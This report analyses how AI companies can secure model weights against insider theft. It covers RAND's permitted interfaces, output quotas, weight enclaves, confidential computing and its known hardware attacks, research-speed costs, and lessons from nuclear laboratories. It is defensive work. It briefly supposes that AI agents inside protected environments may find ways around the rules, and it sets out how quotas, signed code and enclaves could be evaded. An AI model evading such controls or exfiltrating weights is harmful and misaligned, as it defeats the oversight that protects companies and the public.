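From SL3 upwards, RAND wants every authorised user to reach the weights through a "permitted interface" that makes copying difficult. It offers three designs, labelled A, B and C, and says a company's security team may reject any of them or add others:

| Design | What the researcher can do | What prevents theft | RAND's limit on people |
|---|---|---|---|
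| A: reviewed functions | Use functions the security team has certified | The functions are hard to misuse for extracting weights | No number given |
| B: capped output | Run any code beside the weights | Very little data can leave | 100 |
| C: isolated network | Run any code and see unlimited output | The network has no outside connection, and guards keep devices from entering or leaving the room | 50 |

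Only 20 people may make full copies, whichever design they use for other work.

Reviewed functions suit work that follows a pattern. The simplest takes text and returns the model's answer, which is enough for many evaluations. For fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, RAND suggests two functions. The first takes the researcher's input as lists of numbers and returns the output of the model's final layer. The researcher's code then scores that output and calculates how it should change. The second function passes these corrections back through the model, as ordinary training does. A researcher could test a new scoring method this way without seeing the weights. RAND would open both functions only to trusted researchers, presumably because lists of numbers reveal more about a model than text does.

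The drawback is that each new kind of experiment may need a new function, which someone has to write and review. The reviewer also has to notice when a harmless-looking function could leak the weights.

Capping output gives researchers more freedom. In RAND's example, they upload code and data to the server through one connection and receive results through another, which carries at most 400 kilobytes an hour. That is more than enough for reading text, since a person reading 250 words a minute gets through only about 90 kilobytes in an hour. But a remote desktop session using 1 megabit per second would send about 450 megabytes an hour, more than 1,000 times the cap. A company that gave its researchers thin terminals would therefore have to limit the terminals to text or treat them as part of the protected environment.

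The isolated network is a stricter version of the dedicated workstation. RAND considers such a network promising for the most flexible work, though expensive and hard to extend to many people. It also warns that hidden digital devices may become harder for guards to detect. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* recommends a similar combination of vetted functions, rate limits and isolated networks, and explicitly applies it to insiders. Nevo was also the RAND report's first author, so this is not independent support.

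### How a quota adds up

RAND suggests that approved researchers could each receive a quota of 1 gigabyte of output a month, with a hard limit of, for example, 50 accounts. A thief would want a compact copy, such as the 250-gigabyte, 4-bit version of a 1-terabyte model, or even a quarter of it. If thieves spent their entire quotas on stealing weights, the theft would take this long:

| Accounts used | All the weights (250 gigabytes) | A quarter of the weights (62.5 gigabytes) |
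|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 years | 5 years |
| 5 | 4 years | 1 year |
| 50 | 5 months | 5 weeks |
| 100 | 2.5 months | 19 days |

A theft that takes 21 years is pointless because the model will be obsolete long before the theft is complete, but one that takes five months is a serious problem. Fifty researchers are very unlikely to conspire, but an outsider who took over the company's login system might control all 50 accounts at once. The last row matters because RAND would let up to 100 people have output-limited access, and a company might give each of them the same quota.

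Extraction limits protect larger models better because larger models take longer to copy out. A model with 2.8 trillion weights takes up about 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits per weight, so 50 accounts extracting 1 gigabyte each per month would need 28 months to copy it out.

RAND also suggests keeping the total output below, for example, 1 percent of the size of the weights per year. Its quota example far exceeds that limit for a 1-terabyte model, since fifty accounts could remove 600 gigabytes a year, or 60 percent of the size of the original and 240 percent of the size of the 4-bit copy. Meeting the target for the 4-bit copy would mean releasing only 2.5 gigabytes a year in total, or about 4 megabytes per account per month. RAND's 400-kilobyte-an-hour server comes much closer, at 3.5 gigabytes a year.

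The gap widens further under RAND's recommended safety margin, which assumes that the useful part of a model is at most a tenth of its size in memory. For a 1-terabyte model, that is 100 gigabytes, and 1 percent of it is 1 gigabyte. The whole company could then release in a year only as much as the quota example allows one researcher in a month.

A company therefore has to cap the total amount extracted as well as the amount each account can extract. The total cap protects the model if an attacker controls many accounts, and the individual caps stop one account from using up everyone's allowance. The total cap also has to cover every environment that holds the model, because a thief could take different parts from each.

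A cap based on the size of the whole model may also be too high to stop a thief who already has an earlier version. If fine-tuning changed only a small part of the weights, the thief needs only those changes.

### Physical limits and software quotas

At SL4, RAND wants hardware to enforce the limit on everything that leaves the protected environment, for example through low-bandwidth cables. It gives 5 percent of the size of the weights per year as an example, but says the right figure needs more research. For a 1-terabyte model, that allows 50 gigabytes a year. A thief who used the whole allowance would need five years to take the 4-bit copy, or 15 months to take a quarter of that copy.

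A physical limit is hard to evade because nobody can raise it by logging in, and it works even if a thief disguises the data. But unused capacity cannot be saved for when a researcher needs it. At 50 gigabytes a year, the connection carries about 1.6 kilobytes per second, so a 200-kilobyte graph takes about two minutes to transfer. Under the stricter limit of 2.5 gigabytes a year, the same graph takes 42 minutes.

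A software quota could release the graph immediately and subtract it from the month's allowance. That is much more convenient, but whoever administers the software can change the quota. A company could use both, with a generous physical limit as a backstop and a tighter quota for everyday work.

Output limits are also easier to apply to research than to a public service. At roughly 4 bytes per token, a limit of 1.6 kilobytes per second allows about 400 tokens per second, enough for perhaps ten simultaneous conversations at 40 tokens per second each. A company with millions of customers needs far more, so it can't protect its customer-facing servers this way and has to prevent researchers from using them to get around the limits on research servers.

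The experts RAND interviewed disagreed sharply about output limits. Some thought them extremely useful and possible without much harm to legitimate work, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to it. They may have disagreed partly because they had different kinds of work in mind. A limit of four megabytes a month allows more than 1,000 pages of text or about 20 graphs, which might be enough for someone who runs standard tests but far too little for someone who wants to study large amounts of the model's internal data at their own desk. Anthropic has found some limits on outgoing data practical enough to adopt.

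### Separate enclaves for the weights

Thiergart and colleagues would restrict the code that runs beside the weights as well as the data that comes out. Their draft standard for SL5 divides research between two zones. Weight enclaves hold the most dangerous models and all the work that needs direct access to them, including training, fine-tuning and interpretability. A larger network surrounds the enclaves and also has no connection to the outside world. Researchers and AI models can experiment there with code that has not had full human review.

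A researcher might develop a new interpretability method on a less dangerous model in the larger network, then submit the finished code for testing and signing before it runs on the frontier model in an enclave.

The two restrictions cover each other's weaknesses. Signing should stop a researcher from running an obvious copying program, and a physical bandwidth limit should contain the damage if a reviewer approves malicious code by mistake. The paper describes that limit as the hard cap that still works if monitoring and other defences fail.

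They also suggest ways to use less bandwidth. Software inside the enclave could combine results before sending them out, or remove the model's intermediate reasoning from its answers. Or the protected model could send out only a plan for an experiment, and a less capable model would carry it out in the larger network.

The arrangement would greatly change how companies train models. Each enclave must fit in one facility, and no network may connect it directly to another enclave. Anything too large for the bandwidth limit must travel on encrypted physical media. Reinforcement learning that continually sends new weights between data centres would be impossible in its present form. Thiergart and colleagues mention exchanging updates daily on physical media as a speculative substitute, and accept that training across several sites may not be feasible.

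Signed code may also fail to stop composition attacks, in which someone combines approved operations to extract data. Thiergart and colleagues propose two defences: the chip could check that approved operations run only in an approved order, or engineers could merge many small operations into larger ones and verify that these leak nothing, alone or in combination. They don't yet know whether such checks will work for interpretability, where the order of operations depends on the research question, and they haven't settled on an exact bandwidth limit.

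The draft is meant to give companies the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, when attackers might include the most capable states. A company that mainly fears disloyal staff could adopt the bandwidth limit and still let researchers write code interactively in the same environment as the weights. This would be close to RAND's capped environment, with much less disruption to research.

### What confidential computing adds

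Output limits restrict researchers, but the people who run the servers might still read the weights directly from memory. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this. The hardware creates a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, which the server's operating system and administrators cannot read. The hardware can also produce signed evidence of which software is running there, so the company can withhold the decryption key for the weights until it has checked that evidence.

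RAND includes confidential computing at SL4, on three conditions. The hardware must resist physical attacks, the key to the weights must never leave the protected area, and only audited, signed code may run there. That code may output only the model's answers. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed in 2024 that the technology was important, but RAND judged that the version for AI chips was not yet ready for production use.

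AI chips have improved a great deal since then. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes a third generation, in which one protected domain covers 72 graphics processors (GPUs), 36 central processors (CPUs) and the connections between them. NVIDIA says the chips are in full production. It also offers a version for AI labs that run dedicated machines, and advertises up to 98 percent of normal performance.

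Tests on NVIDIA's previous generation, Blackwell, suggest that this figure is achievable for some work. Asad and Grunseid's *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) compared the same machine with protection on and off. When answering queries, a well-configured system lost only 1 to 3 percent of its speed, but one running standard software lost 30 to 40 percent. Training on eight chips lost 10 to 13 percent because the chips had to encrypt everything they sent one another.

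In *The Serialized Bridge*, Yin and Wang (2026) found that calculations on the chip ran at almost full speed, but data moved between the CPU and GPU at about a fifth of its usual rate. This made answering queries 13 to 27 percent slower, though software changes recovered much of the loss. Loading speed also matters to researchers, who load checkpoints all the time. A checkpoint of a 120-billion-parameter model took 287 seconds to load with the default software and 8.4 seconds with a loader designed for protected hardware.

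Both tests used single machines, but companies train frontier models across many connected servers. Asad and Grunseid also did not test whether the protection keeps attackers out.

That protection has known gaps. *CloakLM* (2026) explains that the weights sit unencrypted in the GPU's memory, where access rules keep unauthorised code from reading them. Encrypting that memory would slow every calculation too much. On Blackwell, those rules depend partly on the CPU's own protected area. Thiergart and colleagues point out that manufacturers do not claim this area resists physical attacks. Yin and Wang add that a customer cannot yet verify the software that manages the connections between Blackwell chips.

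In 2025, an attack called TEE.fail exploited this dependence on the CPU. Researchers placed a small device between a memory chip and its slot on the motherboard to defeat the protected areas on Intel and AMD processors. SecurityWeek reported that the device cost less than $1,000 in parts and that the attack also compromised the evidence used to prove that NVIDIA's chips are secure. The attacker needs physical access to the server and control of its operating system, according to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025). Intel (2025) responded that its technology is still not meant to stop such physical attacks.

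A researcher working from a laptop could not carry out the TEE.fail attack alone, but an administrator with access to the data centre might. Even a company that uses confidential computing therefore has reason to keep strict controls on the people who run its servers.

Confidential computing also does not stop a researcher from stealing the weights if their own code runs inside the protected area, because that code has to read the weights to use them. It therefore restricts administrators more than researchers. If a company adopted it without restricting researchers' code or output, an ordinary researcher might become better able to steal the model than the people who run its servers.

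### What the alternative leaves unprotected

The three interfaces do not fit the way many researchers work now. RAND acknowledges that popular debugging and interpretability tools are incompatible with all three, because the tools give the user the full weights. A company could still run those tools inside a capped environment or on an isolated network, but handling the data they produce would be difficult.

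Suppose a researcher records the values from one layer of a model as it reads a 1,000-token text. If the layer produces 10,000 numbers per token, at two bytes each, the recording is 20 megabytes, or about five months' allowance under the strict total cap. The researcher therefore has to analyse the recording inside the environment and bring out only a graph or a summary. The company needs to provide good analysis software there, though some researchers will still need the isolated room.

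Another reason debugging is difficult is that, according to Asad and Grunseid, NVIDIA's tools for examining how code performs on the chip turn off in protected mode because they might leak the contents of memory. An engineer trying to find out why a training run has slowed down would need these tools but couldn't use them. The company could let a few engineers investigate on unprotected machines, but those engineers would regain raw access to whatever model they loaded.

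Output limits also protect large files much better than small ones. Linwei Ding took chip designs and xAI accused Xuechen Li of taking source code, and either could fit within a small quota. A 1-gigabyte allowance holds about 250 million tokens of a model's answers, which a rival could use to train an imitation. A limit on outgoing data also does not stop a researcher from planting a backdoor, because that doesn't require copying anything out. Companies need code review and access rules for these threats even if nobody can steal the weights.

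People also have to run the restrictions by creating accounts, setting quotas, certifying functions, signing code and deciding when an urgent experiment deserves an exception. Each of them can weaken a barrier that others depend on, so they are administrators in the ordinary sense. Some will probably be researchers or machine-learning engineers by training, because security staff may not know enough about model code to judge what it does. Requiring two people to approve each change reduces their individual power, and a physical limit removes some of it, but they still have more power than ordinary users.

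### Who would keep administrator-like power

If a company built these systems properly, its researchers would no longer form a single group:

| Position | Power to steal the weights |
|---|---|
| Using only reviewed functions | Lost, if the functions do not leak |
| Running any code under individual and total output caps | Lost for practical purposes |
| Working with the weights on an isolated network | Lost as long as no device can leave the room |
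| Making full copies | Kept |
| Approving code, quotas or exceptions | Kept, unless someone else must also approve |
| Using tools on an open network | Kept |

Most people who evaluate or fine-tune models could probably move into the first two rows. An outsider who hijacked one of their accounts would get some of the model's outputs and perhaps some valuable code, but not its weights. The company would still have good reason to secure these researchers' computers, but it would be hard to justify a ban on email and web browsing as protection for the weights.

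People who work on the isolated network already use a locked-down computer for that work, so they don't need a second one. Anyone who makes copies or controls the limits, including researchers, should face the full set of administrator-grade controls. So should anyone who still uses the weights with an open connection to the outside world. At a company that has not yet built any of these interfaces, that includes every researcher with raw checkpoint access.

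## What the controls cost in research speed

Administrator-grade controls would slow down the researchers who work under them, and so would the redesigned systems that let a company apply those controls to fewer people. The total loss is hard to estimate because the company bears some losses once, researchers lose time every day, and some experiments are never run, which records of working hours don't show.

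### Where the time goes

Before the controls can start, a company has to buy workstations, copy the software and papers researchers need onto internal servers, and set up an approval system. To stop the most capable states, it also has to build secure buildings and order special hardware years ahead. Thiergart and colleagues began their draft standard with these slow items so that a company could switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. The engineers who do this work aren't improving models in the meantime, but they don't have to repeat it for every experiment.

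Routine inconveniences, such as logging in again or retyping an error message on another computer, are smaller but happen every day. Stricter rules add more of them. Under the draft standard, anyone using the protected network would work in an area with no wireless devices and usually no windows. Two authorised people would have to be present at all times, so a researcher who wanted to stay late would need a colleague to stay too.

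Requesting approval takes little working time, but waiting for it can greatly lengthen a project. Suppose a project consists of 20 one-day experiments, each depending on the result of the last. If each experiment needs an approval that takes half a day, the project takes 30 days instead of 20, even if the researcher spends only five minutes on each request. A single approval for the whole series would add only half a day. Intelligent CISO, a trade magazine, reported an industry survey in which 57 percent of organisations said access requests can take days or weeks. That is weak evidence, but research made up of many short experiments could hardly continue with waits that long. Screening outside data can also cause delays. The draft standard would keep such data in a separate area until software has screened it for hidden attacks, with people reviewing what the software flags.

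Some controls make certain experiments impossible. If only a few megabytes can leave the protected environment each month, a researcher can't study a large recording of a model's activations anywhere else. These losses come mainly from output limits and enclaves, not from workstations or monitoring, so a company that limits extraction instead of restricting researchers removes some obstacles to research but adds others.

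Controls can also disable a researcher's tools even when the experiment can still run. For example, NVIDIA's performance-analysis tools turn off on protected chips. Researchers then have to use a worse tool or build a replacement.

### Would safety research lose more?

Strict security might slow safety research more than it slows work on making models more capable. Safety researchers have no general theory of how an advanced model will behave, so much of their work is testing the most capable model available. They try different kinds of safety training on it and look for gaps in the systems that monitor it. Many people therefore need access to the newest model and freedom to try many kinds of experiments, but security teams want to cut wide access most of all.

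Under strict security, researchers with access to frontier model checkpoints would have to wait for permission to run an experiment, use a new tool, or reopen a workspace that a false alarm had locked. They couldn't export large results that might reveal something about the weights. They also couldn't freely use the newest model as an assistant, because the company wouldn't yet trust it.

Someone can accept all of this and still favour strict security. When a company is building technology that could cause extreme harm, keeping it from attackers matters much more than the lost research speed.

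The argument is about security against the most capable states, which goes well beyond giving researchers a dedicated workstation and logging what they do. It is also stronger for some kinds of safety research than for others. Interpretability researchers would lose a lot because they need the model's internals. People who test monitoring systems often need only the model's inputs and outputs, which a reviewed interface can provide. Capabilities researchers need checkpoints too, so safety research wouldn't automatically lose more. Much would depend on who got the limited places in the most flexible environments. A company under commercial pressure might give them to the teams preparing its next product.

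Biologists have had a similar argument. *Pathogen Security* reports that after the United States tightened its rules on dangerous pathogens, Casadevall and Relman suggested the rules might hinder research on countermeasures and so leave society more vulnerable.

### What other workplaces have measured

Those pathogen rules also provide a rare measurement of scientific output under security controls. Scientific American's *Post-Patriot Act Pathogen Research* reports a study by Elisabeth Casman and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University. Researchers published 17 anthrax papers per million dollars of funding before the rules and three afterwards. For Ebola, the number fell from 14 to six. Discover's *Study* adds that the figures for a comparison microbe stayed the same, and attributes much of the extra cost to record-keeping.

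The nearly sixfold rise in the cost of an anthrax paper may overstate how much similar controls would slow AI research. The government was increasing funding for this research at the time, and the total number of papers rose. New money often pays for equipment and newcomers before it produces papers, which could explain part of the higher cost per paper. Papers per dollar also fell by very different amounts for the two pathogens under the same laws, so the rules probably weren't the only cause. And biologists have to document physical samples, whereas a computer can record access to a checkpoint automatically.

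Studies of software developers cover work closer to AI research. In *Time Warp*, Kumar, Goel and colleagues (2025) invited 6,000 Microsoft developers to a survey in mid-2024 and received 484 complete responses. They compared how developers divided their week among 16 activities with how they wanted to divide it. Developers who spent more time than they wanted on security and compliance were slightly less satisfied. An extra 10 percentage points of the week was associated with a drop of about 0.09 points on a five-point satisfaction scale.

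According to the paper's discussion, such work also harmed productivity, but the link was not significant in its statistical analysis. Spending too much time setting up a development environment was more clearly related to self-rated productivity, which was about 0.16 points lower for every extra 10 percentage points. That result may matter more for researchers on locked-down machines, who could spend hours trying to make an experiment run without a missing package. However, these are correlations from a survey at one company, Microsoft, with a response rate of 8 percent, conducted during a security push.

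Another Microsoft paper, by Houck, Bozarth and colleagues (2026), in *EngThrive*, classified 52 percent of developers' working days as "bad" because of friction. Security and compliance duties were one of five causes, which also included slow software builds and too little uninterrupted time. The paper gives no separate figure for security, so the 52 percent can't be used to estimate how much controls slow research.

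ITPro's *Developers spend 17 hours a week on security* reports a much larger figure, from a survey by the security company Checkmarx in which three in four developers spent over 17 hours a week on security. But those hours include work on vulnerabilities in the software they write, which they would have to do even without access restrictions.

*The Great Authentication Fatigue* (Sasse, Steves and colleagues, 2014) provides the most useful evidence on how controls slow daily work. In the study, 23 employees of a US government organisation, 16 of them researchers, recorded every login for a day. They averaged 23 logins each, and about 9 percent of them went wrong. Typing a username and password took about 10 seconds, so successful logins would have taken the average participant less than four minutes a day.

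The interruption from logging in can waste more time than the typing. Sasse and colleagues cite evidence that switching tasks can affect concentration for the next 20 to 30 minutes. Not every login can waste 20 minutes, since 23 of them would then take up almost the whole working day, but one at a bad moment could waste more time than all the others together. Some participants put off work until they had enough time to make logging in worthwhile, and some didn't pursue new ideas because of "the battle with security". The sample was small and the passwords were old-fashioned, but the participants' jobs were fairly similar to those of AI researchers.

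Hielscher, Friedauer and colleagues (2024), in *Case Study*, asked staff at a German car-parts site about concentration, stress and willingness to suggest ideas as well as time, because timing tasks alone would miss these effects. From 182 valid responses, they found that logging in was the main source of friction, but they didn't report how much time or output staff lost to it.

### How much effort staff will give

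Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008), in *The Compliance Budget*, interviewed 17 employees of two large companies about why they did or didn't follow security policies. Employees weighed the drawbacks and benefits to themselves, including drawbacks they only expected, against what they thought the company would gain or lose. The researchers concluded that people comply with security rules until the effort reaches a certain point, and then comply less and less. They called this limited willingness a compliance budget and said a company should manage it as carefully as its money.

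Two reasonable rules can therefore do harm together. A researcher who uses up their patience on frequent password changes may have little left for keeping sensitive work on a separate computer. A company that adds a demanding control for checkpoints should look for less valuable rules to drop. But seventeen interviews can't show where the limit lies, and it probably varies from person to person.

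In *Learning from “Shadow Security”*, Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse (2014) analysed a larger set of interviews, with 118 employees of a multinational company. Most wanted to be secure, and 108 described taking active steps to protect information. But 47 said that following the rules slowed their work, and 53 said that security had blocked a task. Slow technical support led 38 to find their own solutions. Thirteen described people using colleagues' accounts because getting access took too long. One new team member received access after about four months, when he was about to leave.

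Kirlappos and colleagues report that twelve employees kept copies of files on their own computers because the network connection was unreliable. An AI researcher who did the same with a checkpoint would put the weights on a machine the company had tried to keep them off. They also warn that someone who has to carry two laptops may start doing everything on the one with wider access. A cluster that refuses connections from ordinary laptops would prevent some of these shortcuts, but researchers would still be frustrated.

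The proportions may not hold for AI researchers, because the participants volunteered for the interviews and worked in areas such as finance, marketing, customer service and IT. Researchers may understand the danger better, but they can also write their own software, so they are better able to build a workaround that nobody notices.

### What half an hour a day adds up to

Suppose a company has 500 researchers, and each loses 30 minutes of an eight-hour day to the controls. Together they lose 250 hours a day, the equivalent of about 31 full-time researchers, or 6 percent of the total. The loss depends heavily on how many people the controls cover:

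| Researchers under the controls | Time each loses per day | Loss in full-time researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 30 minutes | 31 |
| 500 | 10 minutes | 10 |
| 50 | 30 minutes | 3 |
| 50 | 2 hours | 12.5 |

Slowing all 500 people by half an hour a day would lose 250 hours of work a day. If only 50 of them need raw access, controls that apply only to those 50 could take five hours a day from each before the company lost as much. A company can therefore impose much stricter controls on a small group for the same loss of time.

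The other 450 would also lose some time, because they would have to use restricted interfaces. If these slowed each of them by 10 minutes a day, the company would lose the equivalent of another nine researchers, for a total of about 12.5, which is still less than half the original loss. But if they lost 30 minutes a day working around bad interfaces, taking away their raw access would save no research time.

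Lost hours are only a rough guide to lost research. A researcher who is waiting for a training run anyway may lose nothing by spending ten minutes on an approval request. People can also catch up after a short interruption. When one Microsoft organisation gave its developers two unplanned days off in 2020, they made up the missing code changes within 14 days, according to Houck and colleagues. Daily delays are harder to make up because they also take time from the days when people would catch up.

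Another Microsoft case suggests that small amounts of time can matter more than their share of the week. An organisation with thousands of developers cut unnecessary meetings, and within eight weeks each developer had gained 2.1 hours of uninterrupted time per week, or about 25 minutes a day. The rate of code changes rose by 13 percent, about four times the increase in a comparison group. However, the teams also used the time to fix old problems in their code, and more code changes don't necessarily mean better software. The result suggests that the 6 percent figure could be too low, though it doesn't show that losing 25 minutes a day would reduce research by the same amount.

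### Losing ground to rivals

A company that accepts slower research while its rivals don't may fall behind. It could lose customers and staff, and if it is more careful than its rivals, a less careful company could end up with the most capable model. Thiergart (2025), first author of the draft SL5 standard, shares part of this concern. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart said that separating information as strictly as US government programmes do would have "prohibitive productivity costs", and that government clearances take too long for the AI industry. This is a good reason not to copy government methods wholesale, but a much weaker reason not to put 50 people on dedicated workstations.

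Theft also helps rivals gain ground. Situational Awareness' *Lock Down the Labs* argues that AI companies will face the full force of foreign espionage as competition intensifies, so more intense competition is also a reason for better security.

The controls protect a company's lead only if they prevent enough theft to make up for the research time they take. Suppose losing 6 percent of research time delays the company's work by 6 percent, or about three weeks a year, and that a theft would wipe out a six-month lead. Controls on all 500 researchers would then have to cut the yearly chance of theft by about 12 percentage points to be worth the delay. If they covered only 50 people and slowed nobody else, the delay would be about two days, and a cut of just over one percentage point would be enough. So the reply that controls protect the lead by preventing theft is much more convincing for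 narrow controls than for broad ones.

This comparison leaves out the harm a stolen model could do to people outside the company. A criminal group might use it for cyberattacks without competing with the company. Because the company bears the burden of the controls while outsiders bear much of the harm from a theft, it may choose less security than the public would want.

Common rules could correct this by placing similar burdens on competitors. They work less well if some rivals are in countries that don't adopt them, or if companies can't tell whether others are obeying them. Fixed costs, such as secure buildings, would also be harder for smaller companies to cover. Thiergart suggested rewarding companies that reach a given security level, for example with cheaper electricity or exemptions from building regulations. Such rewards could offset the burden even without common rules.

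Better tools can reduce the time lost to controls. In the government login study, a password manager cut the time per login from about 10 seconds to four and interrupted people less. Microsoft's onboarding assistant, FirstMate, cut the time new engineers took to submit their first code change by 65 percent, partly by setting up their working environment automatically. Researchers moving into a locked-down environment would face some of the same set-up problems, although FirstMate isn't a security tool.

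Building tools to reduce the time lost to controls takes staff time too. If 500 researchers each lost half an hour a day and ten engineers halved that loss, they would save the equivalent of about 16 researchers, which is more than the engineers' own time. With 50 researchers, the same ten engineers would save the equivalent of fewer than two. A company with a small group under strict controls may do better to accept some inconvenience. Tools also can't make an experiment possible if it requires taking out more data than the company allows.

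### When AI agents do more of the research

Waiting for approval slows research proportionally more when AI agents do the work. A four-hour wait makes a researcher's eight-hour task 50 percent longer, but if an agent can do that task in one hour, the same wait makes it five times as long. Agents can also produce far more requests than people can review. And as models improve, a company gives up more by keeping its newest model away from sensitive research until it trusts that model.

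In other ways, agents could reduce the slowdown. Logging in doesn't distract an agent that works inside the protected environment, and the rules don't frustrate it, although it may still find a way around them. If agents do most of the routine work there, having only a basic terminal also slows researchers less.

AI could also speed up security work. *Access to powerful AI might make computer security radically easier* argues that trusted AI systems (ones that aren't trying to defeat the security measures) could greatly help against insider threats. It presents this as a plausible hypothesis rather than "an airtight case". An AI reviewer might check a routine request in seconds, but a company that relied on it would need good evidence that nobody could trick it into approving a theft.

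The effect on research speed probably depends on whether people have to approve each action or can set the boundaries in advance. Thiergart and colleagues would set boundaries in advance outside their weight enclaves, where agents wouldn't have to wait for full human review. Inside the enclaves, agents would have to wait, so they would speed up interpretability and training much less than work on smaller models.

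## Objections from research culture

Administrator-grade controls could harm research in ways besides taking up researchers' time. Critics fear that the controls would discourage open discussion, signal distrust, drive away talented people, fall unfairly on foreign-born staff, and make dangerous models harder to notice and report. Some of these objections apply to any control, and others only to badly designed ones. American nuclear weapons designers had much the same argument with their overseers after a suspected spying case in 1999, and American biologists who work with dangerous pathogens had it after the anthrax attacks of 2001.

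### Culture at AI companies

*Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that many frontier AI companies began as research labs that prized openness and collaboration. In 2024, Gladstone AI, a firm that advises US government agencies, asked insiders at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other labs about security. The Washington Times (2024) reported that Gladstone found minimal security measures and cavalier attitudes. Some staff worked on their laptops at a nearby Starbucks, and some ran experiments on models without proper supervision. One lab's security official reportedly dismissed the risk of Chinese theft because no Chinese model as good as the lab's own had appeared, which assumes that a thief would reveal a stolen model.

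Perrigo (2024) reported in *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* that Gladstone's study for the government found significant safety concerns among employees, so not everyone at the labs was careless. Google DeepMind replied that it took security seriously. Gladstone wouldn't say which lab had which problem, so its findings can't show how common the problems were.

By 2025, OpenAI had become much stricter. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025), citing the Financial Times, described a system called "tenting", in which only people admitted to a project could see its code and data or discuss it. OpenAI also introduced fingerprint scans for sensitive areas. According to The Decoder, it kept internal systems offline unless someone explicitly approved a connection.

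Tighter security has clearly not ended public dissent among researchers, although those who sign letters or talk to reporters may not be typical. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier labs signed a letter calling for tools to slow automated AI development. In September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and publicly accused both it and OpenAI, a former employer, of acting irresponsibly. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reports that two people still at Anthropic publicly backed some of Coxon's claims. In November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources.

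### Open discussion

Researchers often make progress by showing half-finished results to people outside their project. Nobody can predict which conversations will matter, so a rule that limits people to what they need for their current task will block some useful ones. OpenAI's tenting seems to have had this effect. It slowed development and made it harder for teams to work together, and one person told the Financial Times that "you either had everything or nothing". The same person said the system improved as the company learned to give people access to particular parts of a project.

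*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), RAND's report on protecting research ideas, sets out five security levels, like RAND's scale for model weights. At level 2, teams share sensitive work informally on a need-to-know basis. Level 3 adds formal compartments with codewords and separate non-disclosure agreements. At level 5, nobody may work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments. The report acknowledges that this restriction is particularly hard for AI researchers, who often need to combine ideas from several areas.

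However, all these rules restrict ideas, and a company can protect its weights without such rules. A researcher can explain a result, show a graph and argue about the method without giving a colleague the checkpoint. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat protecting weights and protecting ideas as separate choices, and say a company might reasonably keep its weights at level 4 and its ideas at level 2. The objection is therefore strong against compartments but weak against controls on raw checkpoint access. Any control would still hinder research somewhat, because a sceptical colleague can't always check a surprising result without examining the model directly.

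### Trust and the nuclear weapons laboratories

An employer that monitors its researchers treats people who have done nothing wrong as possible thieves. The researchers may respond by doing only what the rules require, and a few might become resentful enough to cause the harm the monitoring was supposed to prevent. The US nuclear weapons laboratories are the best-documented example of this breakdown in trust.

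In 1999, Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwanese-American scientist at Los Alamos National Laboratory, was suspected of giving nuclear secrets to China. Prosecutors never charged him with espionage, according to Fox News, but *Energy Dept. Polygraph Program Expanded* (2000) reports that he admitted a single felony, mishandling classified information, because he had downloaded secret data about nuclear weapons.

The Department of Energy, which owns the laboratories, responded by ordering several thousand employees to take polygraph tests. *DOE lie-detector tests for employees criticized* (Saldarini, 1999) reported that more than 300 weapons designers at Los Alamos signed a petition against the policy. Senior scientists at Sandia National Laboratories, another weapons laboratory, reviewed the evidence in *Polygraphs and Security* (1999) and found no adequate scientific basis for assuming that the tests could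 identify spies. Congress passed a law expanding the programme anyway. *New Law Raises Concern About Morale at Weapons Laboratories* (American Institute of Physics, 2000) estimated that the law would add as many as 5,000 people.

The scientists had a good statistical argument. National Research Council's *Responsible Research with Biological Select Agents and Toxins* (2009) gives an example of 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies, who take a fairly accurate polygraph test:

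| How the examiners set the test | Spies caught | Loyal employees who fail | Chance that someone who fails is a spy |
|---|---|---|---|
| To catch most spies | 8 of 10 | 1,598 | 0.5 percent |
| To avoid false alarms | 2 of 10 | About 40 | About 5 percent |

The Energy Secretary asked the Commission on Science and Security, led by former deputy defence secretary John Hamre, to examine the dispute. Its 2002 report, *Science and Security in the 21st Century*, found that collaboration between scientists and security staff had been "badly damaged". The commission met no scientist who thought protecting national security information was unimportant, but the two sides disagreed about what needed protection, how much and by what means. In *Science and Security at Risk*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, Hamre adds that security staff didn't trust scientists to protect secrets without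 detailed rules, while scientists thought the rules were mainly for show.

Evidence that the laboratories lost staff is weaker. Hamre reported a decline in morale that was worst at the three weapons laboratories. Hoffman (2000) reported in *Polygraph Bill Raises Concerns* that several scientists had abandoned weapons work at Los Alamos in 1999 and that talk of leaving had increased. No published count appears to compare departures with those in earlier years, or to separate the effect of the polygraphs from that of the investigations and angry speeches in Congress.

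The commission wanted the department to use polygraphs mainly in investigations and only sparingly for screening. It also proposed concentrating security on the most sensitive work, which Hamre compared to protecting a few islands instead of the whole ocean. According to AIP, the department said it had begun to carry out 39 of the 45 recommendations. About a decade later, Lab Manager reported that a National Academies committee still saw a need to rebuild trust between the laboratories' managers and the federal agency overseeing them, even though safety and security no longer required special attention.

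Weapons scientists worked at government-owned sites, and many had accepted clearances and secrecy long before the polygraphs. AI researchers at private companies mostly haven't, so they might react more angrily to the same treatment. But the department tested thousands of people, whereas RAND's limit for direct work with the weights at SL3 is 50. Nobody can memorize a terabyte of weights the way a weapons scientist can memorize valuable design knowledge, so an AI company can rely more on limits on copying and less on examining people's characters.

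Such limits would also have addressed Lee's proven offence, downloading files, more directly than a polygraph. The commission found that the department gave too little priority to computer security.

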